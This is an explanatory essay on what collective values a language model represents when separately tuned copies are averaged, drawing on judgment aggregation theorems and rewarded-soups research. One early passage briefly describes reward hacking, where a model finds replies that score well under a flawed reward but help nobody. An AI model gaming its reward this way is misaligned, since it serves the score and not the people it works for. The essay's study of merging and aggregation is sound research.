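# What collective values a model represents when separately tuned copies are merged

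## Separate tuning, merging, and the problem of group judgment

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines model merging as combining the parameters of multiple neural networks into a single model without additional training. The technique developed as a way to combine abilities. For example, if one team has a model that writes good code and another has one that speaks good Japanese, an average of the two can do both. But people also tune models towards what they want, and they want different things. A hospital, a publisher and a regulator might each tune a copy of the same model to their own standards, then agree to average the three copies. The merged model gives one answer to each request, and it is not obvious whose standards that answer follows.

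Judgment aggregation, an older field that began with courts, studies how a group can form consistent views from its members' views. It offers a precise way to state the question about merged models.

### How a party tunes its copy

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Repeating this step gives a probability to every possible reply, and these probabilities together are the model's policy. A long list of numbers, called parameters, determines the policy. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, describes a language model with 111 billion parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, which changes what the model is likely to write.

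Several parties start from one shared model, the base model. A party here is any person, group or organisation that tunes its own copy towards what it wants. To do so it needs a reward, a number that scores how well a reply suits it. The reward often comes from a second model, which the party trains on people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual objective, which appears in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and which Cohere also used, is

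$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big) \right]$$

where x is a prompt, y is a reply drawn from the policy π, r_i is the reward of party i, and π_0 is the policy of the base model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and equals zero when they match. The number β sets the price of drifting from the base.

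The penalty is there because rewards are imperfect. A model that only maximises a flawed reward may find replies that score well but help nobody, a failure known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, adds that the penalty steadies training when the reward is noisy.

For example, suppose the base model is equally likely to answer a certain request or refuse it, and the party's reward is 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The tuned copy then answers 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98 per cent with β = 0.25. So each party's copy is already a compromise between that party's reward and the base model, before any other party is involved.

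### How an organiser merges the copies

Write θ_0 for the base model's parameters and θ_i for those of party i after tuning. The difference between them is the party's update:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

The machine-learning literature also calls it a task vector, the name that Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses. Someone then has to set up the merge: choose the method, the share each party gets, and the test that decides whether the result is good enough. Call that person or body the organiser. In weight averaging, the simplest method, the organiser gives each party a merging coefficient λ_i. The coefficients are never negative and sum to one, and every parameter of the merged model is the weighted average of the parties' values for it:

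$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Substituting θ_0 + τ_i for θ_i in the first form gives the second. If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53 in three tuned copies, the updates are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.03. Their equally weighted average is +0.02, so the merged model gets 0.52. The same calculation applies to every parameter in the network. *ACLArena* (2026) points out that an organiser can drop the requirement that the coefficients sum to one, and then amplify or weaken individual updates; the result is no longer an average.

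Averaging models' parameters differs from averaging their outputs. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, distinguish ensembling, which leaves the source models intact and combines their predictions, from weight aggregation, which computes a new set of parameters. An ensemble has to run all its members for every request. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives this as one reason for merging. Another reason it gives is that finished texts have no meaningful average.

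Averaging two networks trained from different random starts can mix unrelated parts. The units inside a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so the two networks may hold the same skill in different positions. Copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem because tuning moves the parameters only a little and leaves each unit in roughly its old role. Song and Zheng show that the loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) at the midpoint between two copies exceeds the average of their two losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. Copies that stay close to the base are also close to each other, so the excess is small.

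However, the bound applies to only one error score at a time. If the score measures how badly a model serves party 1, party 2's copy may score very badly, and the average of a good score and a terrible one guarantees party 1 very little. The mathematics therefore explains why a merged model still writes fluent, competent text, but not how it behaves where the parties disagree.

### Why parties tune apart

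Training one model on everyone's data and wishes at once would avoid the merge, but often the parties cannot or will not do that. *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, says data owners worry that once they hand over data, they cannot withdraw it, monitor its use, keep its value to themselves or get credit for it. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies that hold text a Danish-language model needs but that they may not share. The FlexOlmo method lets each of them train a module locally and contribute only the module. It keeps the modules separate inside a larger network and directs each piece of text to some of them. This makes it related to weight averaging but not a form of it, though the reason for training separately applies to both.

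Cost is another reason to merge models. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report by KBTG Labs, part of a Thai banking technology group, describes an equal-weight average of three models descended from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. One is Alibaba's own instruction-following version, Qwen3-8B. The ThaiLLM project made another by further training on 63 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Thai, and KBTG made the third by tuning Qwen3-8B on finance. The merge itself needs no graphics processors. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the merged model scored 85.2 per cent on questions from a professional finance exam, against 80.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and 67.8 against 59.0 per cent on a Thai school-leaving test.

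Equal coefficients did not mean equal influence in this merge. KBTG started its finance model from Qwen3-8B, so that model contains Alibaba's update as well as its own. Write q for Alibaba's update, t for the Thai one and f for what KBTG added. The average is then

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}t + \tfrac{1}{3}(q+f) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}t + \tfrac{1}{3}f$$

and Alibaba's tuning enters with twice the weight of either of the others. The report also measured how often the models refuse harmful requests. With reasoning switched off and no safety instructions in the prompt, the merged model refused slightly less often than Qwen3-8B (30.0 against 34.6 per cent). With safety instructions it refused more often (94.7 against 85.3 per cent). An organiser who knew only the coefficients could hardly have predicted that pair of changes.

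Another advantage of merging is that the organiser can settle trade-offs late, as Cohere did with Command A. Its teams trained six specialist models in parallel, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. They merged the six by weight averaging, trained six new specialists from the merged model, and merged again. They chose the coefficients by hand, testing candidate merges on about 500 measures, and could rebalance the model without retraining. Raising a specialist's coefficient usually improved the model in that specialist's field, but Cohere described the damage in other fields as "much less predictable". Cohere also found that merging good specialists did not guarantee a model that people liked, and added a final round of tuning on human preferences.

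Merging is also common outside companies. According to Crisostomi, roughly 30 per cent of the models on a public leaderboard of open language models are merged. Developers can also combine specialist models in other ways. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2's developers combined its specialist models by training one model on text the specialists had generated.

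In all these cases, the contributors had compatible goals, as Cohere's code and mathematics teams did. Values are harder to merge because one party may object to exactly what another considers a gain. Ordinary tuning deals with such disagreement before training starts. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard methods as compressing people's differing preferences into a single reward. When each party tunes with its own reward, those preferences have not yet been combined, so the merge has to combine them.

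### Three parties and one request

Suppose a user asks a model how to get around the copy protection on a textbook they bought. Three parties each judge three propositions: the request is lawful, answering does more good than harm, and the model should answer. The parties all agree that the third is true if and only if the first two are.

| | The request is lawful | Answering does more good than harm | The model should answer |
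|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Party 2 | yes | no | no |
| Party 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Party 2 thinks the user is within the law but that such instructions do damage once they spread. Party 3 thinks the instructions would be useful but the act illegal. Each party's row follows the rule, but the bottom row, which shows the majority view, breaks it. Two of the three parties accept that the request is lawful, and two accept that answering does more good than harm, yet two reject the conclusion that follows. No party has reasoned badly, but by voting on each proposition in turn, the group has arrived at an inconsistent position.

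The propositions under judgment, together with their negations, are called the agenda, and the ones that a party or group accepts are called its judgment set. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List defines two procedures that avoid the inconsistent row.

Under the **premise-based procedure**, the group takes a majority vote on each reason and derives the conclusion from the results. Here both reasons pass, so the model should answer.

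Under the **conclusion-based procedure**, each member draws a conclusion privately and the group votes on the conclusion alone. Here the vote is two to one against, so the model should refuse. The group makes no collective judgment on the reasons.

The same three parties, with the same opinions, get opposite behaviour from the model depending on the procedure. Each procedure has advantages. The conclusion-based one gives most parties the behaviour they would have chosen alone, and it lets people who disagree about reasons settle on an action. In List's example, a legislature unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat, but its members would vote down any official statement of why. The drawback is that the group cannot explain its decision. A user who asks why the model refused cannot be given a reason that the group holds, because most parties think the request is lawful and most think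 an answer would do good.

The premise-based procedure always yields a decision with reasons behind it, but most of the members, or even all of them, may reject that decision. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour, so the premise-based procedure commits them to making it.

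List and Pettit also mention a third option, which is to keep the majority's conclusion but overturn its verdict on one of the reasons. In the table above, that would mean declaring the request unlawful or the answer harmful, and the votes provide no basis for choosing between the two.

### From the courtroom to a general problem

The pattern in the table comes from the American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In their example, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it, and the judges split as the three parties do. The defendant wins if the court counts the judges' verdicts, but loses if it counts their votes on each issue and applies the law to the results. Legal scholars named this the doctrinal paradox.

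Accounts of the doctrinal paradox's origin differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces it to a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager, and mentions that Poisson in 1837 and the Italian jurist Vacca in 1921 had noticed similar problems. *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (Mongin 2012) says that the paradox first appears in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone, not in the 1986 article, and becomes central in Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 paper.

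The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group that has to reason together, such as a committee, party or church, faces the same difficulty, which he renamed the discursive dilemma. He also described it in terms of premises and conclusions, where the lawyers had spoken of issues and cases. A year later, List and Pettit formalized the problem and proved that no procedure that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid it, so it is not limited to majority voting.

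Mongin insists that renaming the doctrinal paradox the discursive dilemma also changed the problem. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the group's whole set of judgments. List and Pettit obtain that contradiction by having the judges vote on the legal rule as well as the issues. A court that votes only on the issues can apply the law to them afterwards. The difference matters for a merged model because no one outside the network applies the parties' shared rule, so the network can follow that rule only if the averaging preserved it too.

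### Which procedure does averaging resemble?

Suppose the three parties each tune a copy to their own row of the table, and an organiser averages the copies with equal coefficients. If the merged model answers yes to all three questions, it behaves as a premise-based group would. If it refuses and shows no settled view on the reasons, it looks like a conclusion-based group. It might instead reproduce the inconsistent majority row, one party's row, or a pattern that no party or voting procedure would produce. The question is which of these results, if any, averaging tends to produce.

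The averaging formula does not settle the matter, because nothing in it corresponds to a proposition or a vote. List and Pettit restrict judgments to plain acceptance or rejection and treat degrees of confidence as a separate problem, whereas a model's policy consists of probabilities. Someone therefore has to decide how likely a "yes" must be before it counts as the model's judgment. The writers discussed here were thinking of courts, committees and legislatures, and no published work seems to have applied their theorems to averaged parameters, so the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures.

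The reward used in tuning scores only the reply, so parties 2 and 3 would both give a high score to a refusal of the textbook request, despite their opposite reasons. Those reasons would lead to different scores only on other requests, such as one that is plainly lawful and harmful or one that is plainly illegal and useful, and only if the parties included such requests when they tuned. Whether the copies hold anything like separate judgments on lawfulness and harm, which an average could then combine, therefore depends on what each party chose to reward.

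## What the theorems on group judgment rule out and allow

Majority voting left the three parties with an inconsistent position on the textbook request. List and Pettit's theorem shows that no other voting rule can guarantee consistency if it meets the theorem's three conditions. Weight averaging violates one of these conditions, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the theorem does show which property averaging loses.

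### The List–Pettit theorem

A rule here takes one judgment set from each party and returns one for the group. List and Pettit require every judgment set, including the group's, to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. A set is complete if, for each proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation, consistent if it never contains both, and deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from those in the set.

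The agenda must include at least two basic propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of each. The textbook agenda meets this condition because the parties' shared rule makes "the model should answer" equivalent to "the request is lawful and answering does more good than harm".

The conditions on the rule are:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and closed judgment sets.
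- **Anonymity.** If the parties swap judgment sets among themselves, the group's judgments stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which parties accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem says that no rule can meet all three conditions and always return a complete, consistent and closed set.

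The proof uses the fact that anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat alike any propositions with the same number of supporters. In the textbook case, two parties accept that the request is lawful, two accept that answering does more good than harm, and two accept that the model should not answer. The rule must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces the group to accept that the model should answer, which implies that the request is lawful, and the group has rejected that.

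Adding parties in pairs, one accepting everything and one rejecting everything, extends the argument to larger odd numbers because the three counts stay equal. For an even number, a case where half the parties accept the conclusion and half reject it is enough, because the rule must then accept both the conclusion and its negation, or neither.

Requiring a two-thirds majority or even unanimity does not help, since those rules also depend only on the number of supporters. However, the theorem shows only that such rules fail for some combinations of opinions, and a particular group of parties may never hold one of those combinations.

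### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about judgments

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. It forbids a group to treat reasons differently from conclusions, so it rules out the premise-based procedure. A weaker condition, independence, still requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, but it lets the way it depends on them vary from one proposition to the next.

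Independence comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rankings. Suppose the parties rank three possible replies to the textbook request: full instructions (x), a general explanation (y) and a refusal (z). Party 1 ranks them x, y, z; party 2 ranks them y, z, x; and party 3 ranks them z, x, y. Two parties prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow showed that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always returns a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence, meaning that it compares each pair of options using only the members' views on that pair, must copy the ranking of one member, the dictator.

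A ranking can be written as a set of judgments by treating each comparison as a proposition. Party 1 accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". Of the eight ways to answer yes or no to these three propositions, six correspond to rankings and two are circular. The majority answers yes, yes and no, the same pattern as in the textbook table.

*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) uses this translation to derive Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from a more general theorem about judgments. By the general theorem, if an agenda has rich enough logical connections, the only rules that satisfy universal domain, independence and unanimity, and always return complete and consistent judgments, are dictatorships. Unanimity means that the group accepts whatever every member accepts.

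In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) determined exactly which finite agendas are rich enough. The main requirement is that a chain of deductions can lead from any position on any proposition to any position on any other. Each deduction may take some further judgments as given. The other requirement excludes a rare type of agenda whose only constraints concern whether the number of accepted propositions is odd or even.

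The textbook agenda does not meet the main requirement, because a "no" on lawfulness leads to a "no" on answering, but no chain of deductions leads from a "no" to a "yes". Rules without a dictator are therefore possible, though Dokow and Holzman report that all of them are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition only if every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it. If the subgroup is all three parties, the group rejects all three propositions. These judgments are consistent, but they commit the group to calling the request unlawful and the answer harmful when two of the three parties disagree on each point.

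This way out depends on treating "yes" and "no" differently, since a "yes" requires every party to agree and any one party can therefore force a "no". *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) shows that no anonymous rule that treats each proposition and its negation alike can always return complete and consistent judgments, even on agendas as simple as the textbook one.

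A small addition to the agenda also removes this possibility. Suppose the parties must judge a fourth proposition, that the model should at least discuss copy protection in general terms, and they agree that it is true if and only if at least one of the two reasons holds. Anyone who accepts the fourth proposition and rejects one reason must accept the other, so a "no" can now lead to a "yes". Dokow and Holzman show that an agenda of this form allows only dictatorships. An organiser who adds questions on which the merged model should be coherent may therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable.

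Dropping the unanimity requirement allows few additional rules. In their work on Arrow's theorem, Dietrich and List show that a systematic rule without this requirement must either copy one member's judgments or reverse all of that member's judgments. Their result covers the textbook agenda. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's analysis to independent rules that may override a unanimous group.

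### Does weight averaging meet the conditions?

These theorems are about rules that combine individual judgments into group judgments, but weight averaging combines parameters. The theorems' conditions can therefore be interpreted as applying either to the parameters or to the models' answers.

| Condition | Applied to parameters | Applied to answers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Holds: an average always exists | Holds in that the merged model always gives some reply |
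| Anonymity | Holds if the coefficients are equal | Not guaranteed |
| Unanimity | Holds | Not guaranteed, though likely when the updates are small |
| Independence | Holds | Fails |
| Consistency | Has no meaning for single parameters | Not guaranteed |

With equal coefficients, the average doesn't depend on which party supplied which copy. This guarantee is weaker than anonymity over judgments. If parties 1 and 2 exchanged opinions and each tuned a fresh copy with its own data and settings, the new copies would not be the old ones swapped, and the merged model might behave differently.

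Independence holds for parameters because each merged parameter depends only on the parties' values for that parameter. It fails for answers even in the most favourable case, where tuning has moved the parameters so little that the model's scores change almost in proportion. The merged model's score for a reply is then close to the average of the copies' scores for it. Suppose a positive score means that the model answers a request and a negative one means that it refuses. If three copies score +5, −1 and −1, the average is +1 and the merged model answers. If they score +1, −1 and −1, the average is −⅓ and it refuses. One copy answers and two refuse in both cases, so the copies' answers do not determine the merged model's answer.

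When the parameters move further, even unanimity can fail. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, and answer yes if their product exceeds 0.5. If one party's copy has a = b = 1 and another's has a = b = −1, both products are 1, so both copies answer yes. Their average has a = b = 0 and answers no. If both copies had a = b = 1, the average would answer yes too. Tuned copies of one large base model rarely end up in such opposite positions, but the averaging formula doesn't rule it out.

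The theorems therefore do not apply to weight averaging, because it does not satisfy independence over answers. They do not show that a merged model must contradict itself or follow a dictator, or that it will be consistent. Other procedures, such as the premise-based one, also give up independence, but they guarantee consistency and averaging does not.

Giving up independence also has practical disadvantages. Under independence, an organiser could predict the merged model's answer to the textbook request by asking the three copies that one question. Without it, party 2's tuning on medical questions may alter the answer about textbooks, because both depend on the same parameters. Cohere had difficulty predicting how a larger share for one specialist would affect the other fields, as one would expect from a procedure without independence. Independence also protects a group against anyone who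 tries to steer its view on one proposition by adding others to the agenda.

### Ways out for a group

Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, warns against reading impossibility theorems as proof that groups cannot aggregate judgments at all. Many aggregation rules exist, but each lacks some desirable property, and different rules can lead to different decisions. List and Pettit examine what a group gains by relaxing each of the theorems' conditions.

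Relaxing universal domain helps when the parties disagree in an orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) defines one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. The parties satisfy it if they can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, all who accept it stand on one side of all who reject it. The three parties in the textbook case cannot form such a line. Each is alone in its view on one proposition (party 1 on answering, party 2 on harm, party 3 on lawfulness), so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

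Now suppose party 3 comes to think that the answer would also do more harm than good:

| | The request is lawful | Answering does more good than harm | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Party 2 | yes | no | no |
| Party 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The parties now run from permissive to strict, and the majority row is consistent and identical to party 2's. List proves that this always happens with an odd number of aligned members, because the middle member is on the majority side of every proposition, so the majority view matches that member's consistent view. He also proves that majority voting is the only rule that meets the remaining conditions for such groups. Majorities can also be consistent in groups that aren't aligned.

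An organiser can check for alignment before a merge by asking all the copies the same questions. If the copies are aligned, their majority position is consistent, and the merged model can be judged against it. The merged model may still depart from that position, because averaging can give a different result from majority voting. In the earlier example with scores of +5, −1 and −1, the merged model gave the same answer as the copy that scored +5, because that score outweighed the other two.

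Relaxing anonymity means letting one party decide, at least when the group would otherwise contradict itself. List and Pettit compare this to a company whose directors keep its decisions coherent but have to answer to the shareholders. In a merge, the extreme version gives one party a coefficient of one and the others zero.

Relaxing systematicity gives the premise-based procedure. It works only if the chosen premises are logically independent of each other, as lawfulness and harm are here. Otherwise the group's judgments on the premises can contradict each other. The members must also agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit doubt that they always will: "One individual's conclusion may be another's premise". A party certain that the model should refuse such requests might start from the refusal and infer the harm. Weight averaging offers no way to mark some propositions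 as premises, so an organiser who wanted this procedure would have to apply it outside the merge.

Finally, a group can give up completeness and accept only propositions with very broad support. If the agenda has k propositions, not counting negations, requiring the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members rules out inconsistency. The textbook agenda has three propositions, so each needs more than two thirds of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. The group then has no view on lawfulness, on harm or on whether to answer. A committee can adjourn at that point, but a model still has to reply to the user.

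### Degrees of belief

Another possible way out is to let the parties have different degrees of confidence in each proposition. Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, considers combining jurors' probability estimates instead of their yes-or-no verdicts.

The main result for present purposes is in Dietrich and List (2017), *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. Each member assigns a probability to every proposition on the agenda, and the probabilities must be coherent, which means that they fit together as parts of a single probability distribution. The group's probabilities must be coherent too. Independence now says that the group's probability for a proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for it. Unanimity says that if every member is certain of a proposition, the group is certain of it. On a large class of agendas,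 conditions of this kind leave only linear pooling:

$$P(A) = \sum_i \lambda_i P_i(A)$$

where P_i(A) is member i's probability for proposition A, and the weights λ_i are non-negative, sum to one and are the same for every proposition.

The size of the class depends on how much unanimity the rule must respect. The textbook agenda belongs to it under a fairly strong requirement that also covers conditional certainty. If every member could be certain of one proposition given another, the group must be able to be certain of it too. To belong under this requirement, an agenda needs more than four propositions, counting negations but not trivially true or false ones. At least three of them must be inconsistent together, although any smaller selection of those is consistent. The textbook agenda has six propositions, and "lawful", "more good than harm" and "should not answer" are inconsistent in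 this way. If the rule has to preserve only unconditional certainty, the textbook agenda allows other rules as well.

Conditions like those that produced a dictator for yes-or-no judgments therefore produce an average for probabilities. Dietrich and List explain the difference by writing yes as 1 and no as 0. A weighted average of ones and zeros usually falls between 0 and 1, and such a value is not a permitted judgment. The average is always 1 or 0 only if one member, the dictator, has all the weight.

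Linear pooling averages probabilities, while weight averaging averages parameters. The theorem on linear pooling does not apply to weight averaging, because a network's probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters. Even when the network's scores are linear in its parameters, averaging the parameters averages the scores, which gives geometric rather than linear pooling. The theorem instead describes a best case, in which the merged model's probabilities are exactly the average of the parties' and so are coherent whenever theirs are.

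### From coherent probabilities back to contradiction

Suppose each of the three original parties is certain of its row in the textbook table. With equal weights, linear pooling gives:

| | The request is lawful | Answering does more good than harm | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Party 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Party 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

These averages are coherent. They match the beliefs of someone who gives each of the three parties a one-in-three chance of being right about everything. That person can consistently think each reason probably holds but doubt that both do.

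The inconsistency returns when the group has to turn its probabilities into yes-or-no judgments. If it accepts every claim with a probability above one half, it accepts that the request is lawful and that answering does more good than harm, but rejects answering, as in the majority row.

The lottery paradox is a similar problem. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Someone who believes every claim that probable will believe that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn (2007) drew on work on this paradox to prove a variation of List and Pettit's theorem. Their version places different constraints on the agenda and on the members' opinions, but it also covers voting rules that violate independence. This matters for weight averaging because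 giving up independence is not generally enough to escape every impossibility result.

A higher threshold can prevent the contradiction. If three propositions cannot all be true, at most two are true in any possible case, so their probabilities add up to at most 2 and cannot all exceed two thirds. But a group that requires more than two thirds accepts nothing in the textbook case. In other cases it may accept both reasons and still withhold judgment on the conclusion, for example if each reason has a probability of 0.8 and the probability that both are true is 0.6.

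A model that always gives its most likely answer says yes to a yes-or-no question whenever the probability of yes is above one half. If a merged model has reproduced the averages in the table perfectly, it will tell one user that a request is lawful, tell a second that answering would do more good than harm, and tell a third that it should not answer. This inconsistency comes entirely from answering each question separately, not from an error in the merge. Drawing each answer at random according to its probability does not solve this, because three separate draws break the parties' shared rule 13 times in 27, or about 48 per cent of the time.

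If a user asks all three questions in one conversation, a coherent model can use its earlier answers to keep all three consistent, but its answers then depend on the order of the questions. If the user first asks whether the model should answer, it will most likely say no. If the user first asks about lawfulness, it will most likely say yes, and it is then evenly split on the other reason and therefore on whether to answer. A test that asks about reasons and conclusions in separate conversations could therefore find a contradiction that never appears within one conversation.

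### When the parties' copies are already inconsistent

These theorems may still be relevant to tuned language models, even though they all assume members with consistent judgments and a tuned model may well contradict itself from one prompt to the next.

List and Pettit anticipated this objection for human groups. They grant that people rarely meet the standard, but argue that assuming they do makes their theorem stronger. A rule that has to work for inconsistent members also has to work for consistent ones, and the theorem shows that it already fails for those.

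The reply settles the logical point, but the objection still affects what an organiser can fairly demand of a merged model. If every copy inherits the same contradiction from the base model, no rule can satisfy both unanimity, which requires keeping the contradiction, and consistency, which requires removing it. A contradiction in the merged model is therefore evidence about the merge only if the organiser has first put the same questions to each copy. Contradictions already in the copies come from the base model or the tuning, while those that appear only after averaging may be of the kind the theorems describe.

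## The view that averaging weights averages the parties' aims

The theorems on group judgment start from what the parties accept and reject. But each party tunes its copy with a reward, which also measures how much better one reply is than another. If averaging the parameters averaged the rewards too, the merged model's objective would be a weighted sum of the parties' aims, with the merging coefficients as the weights.

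In the textbook case, suppose parties 2 and 3 score a refusal 1 and an answer 0, and party 1 does the reverse. With equal weights, a refusal has an average reward of 2/3 and an answer 1/3, so the best model for the average reward refuses, which matches the result of a majority vote on the conclusion. Unlike a vote, the average also reflects how strongly each party prefers an outcome, so if party 1 scored an answer 3, the best model would answer. An organiser could call either outcome a fair compromise, because every party's reward counts toward the average at a known weight. Whether weight averaging produces that compromise depends on how long the parties tune and on the shape of their rewards.

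### One step from the base model

For very short tuning, it does. Write J_i(θ) for the objective of party i, which is its expected reward minus the penalty for drifting from the base model. The gradient ∇J_i(θ_0) lists how fast that objective rises as each parameter of the base model increases. In one step of gradient ascent, the party moves its parameters a small distance along the gradient, with η as the step size:

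$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \eta\,\nabla J_i(\theta_0)$$

The organiser then averages the copies:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i = \theta_0 + \eta\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla J_i(\theta_0) = \theta_0 + \eta\,\nabla\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i J_i\Big)(\theta_0)$$

The last expression is one gradient step on the weighted average of the objectives. The organiser therefore gets the same model as if the parties had pooled their rewards and trained together. The derivation requires only that the objectives have gradients, so it holds even if the parties want opposite things. A party whose objective rises steeply contributes a larger update, so the average also reflects the strength of each party's preferences.

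### Longer training

After the first step, each party computes its next gradient at its own new parameters and no longer at a shared point. Crisostomi works out the consequences for full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. Merging after one step matches joint training exactly. After more steps, the two differ by a term of order η² that depends on curvature, plus smaller terms. For two steps and a plain weighted average, the difference is

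$$\theta_{\text{merge}} - \theta_{\text{joint}} = \eta^2\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i H_i g_i - \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i H_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big)\Big] + O(\eta^3)$$

where g_i is party i's gradient at the base model and H_i is its curvature, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If all the parties have the same curvature, the bracket is zero, however much their gradients disagree. At this order, disagreement about direction does no harm unless the objectives also bend differently.

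Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the first step shapes much of the later training. Crisostomi found that merging models after one pass through their training data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The total change in the weights also kept roughly its initial direction. Its cosine similarity with the change from the first pass (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was above 0.8 after two passes and above 0.6 after ten.

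The proof does not extend to the optimisers that developers normally use for language models, as Crisostomi acknowledges. One of them, Adam, rescales the steps so that its first step moves every parameter about the same distance whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for some parameter is +9 for party 1 and −1 for party 2. Their first steps under Adam cancel when averaged, whereas a step on the average objective, with a gradient of +4, would move the parameter in party 1's direction. Averaging the weights then loses the information about the strength of each party's preference, which is what made averaging attractive.

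### Rewarded soups

The best evidence for the view comes from full-length tuning. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed training one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaging the copies' weights with coefficients that suit the user. The usual alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains a new model for each weighting of the rewards that someone might want. With two rewards, the *Rewarded soups* method needs two training runs, after which averaging gives every intermediate trade-off without further training.

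The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that, for every reward R_k and all coefficients,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

In words, the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the copies do on average. The second hypothesis concerns the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off:

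$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i = 1\Big\}\ \text{ covers the Pareto front of } \{R_i\}$$

Under the second hypothesis, the copies can be averaged to achieve any outcome on the Pareto front. That would make merging a good compromise, whereas the first hypothesis only rules out a collapse in quality.

A lemma connects the second hypothesis to averaged aims. If the hypothesis holds, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, R̂ = Σ μ_i R_i, some coefficients λ_i make the merged model maximise R̂. A model that maximises R̂ must lie on the Pareto front, because a model that was better for one party and worse for none would score higher. By the hypothesis, some average of the copies earns the same rewards, so it also maximises R̂.

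The lemma does not guarantee that the right coefficients λ_i equal the weights μ_i. Rame and colleagues found that setting them equal came close to the best result in image captioning. For recommender systems, *RecSoup* (2026) reports that using people's preference weights directly as coefficients consistently gave worse trade-offs than learning the coefficients.

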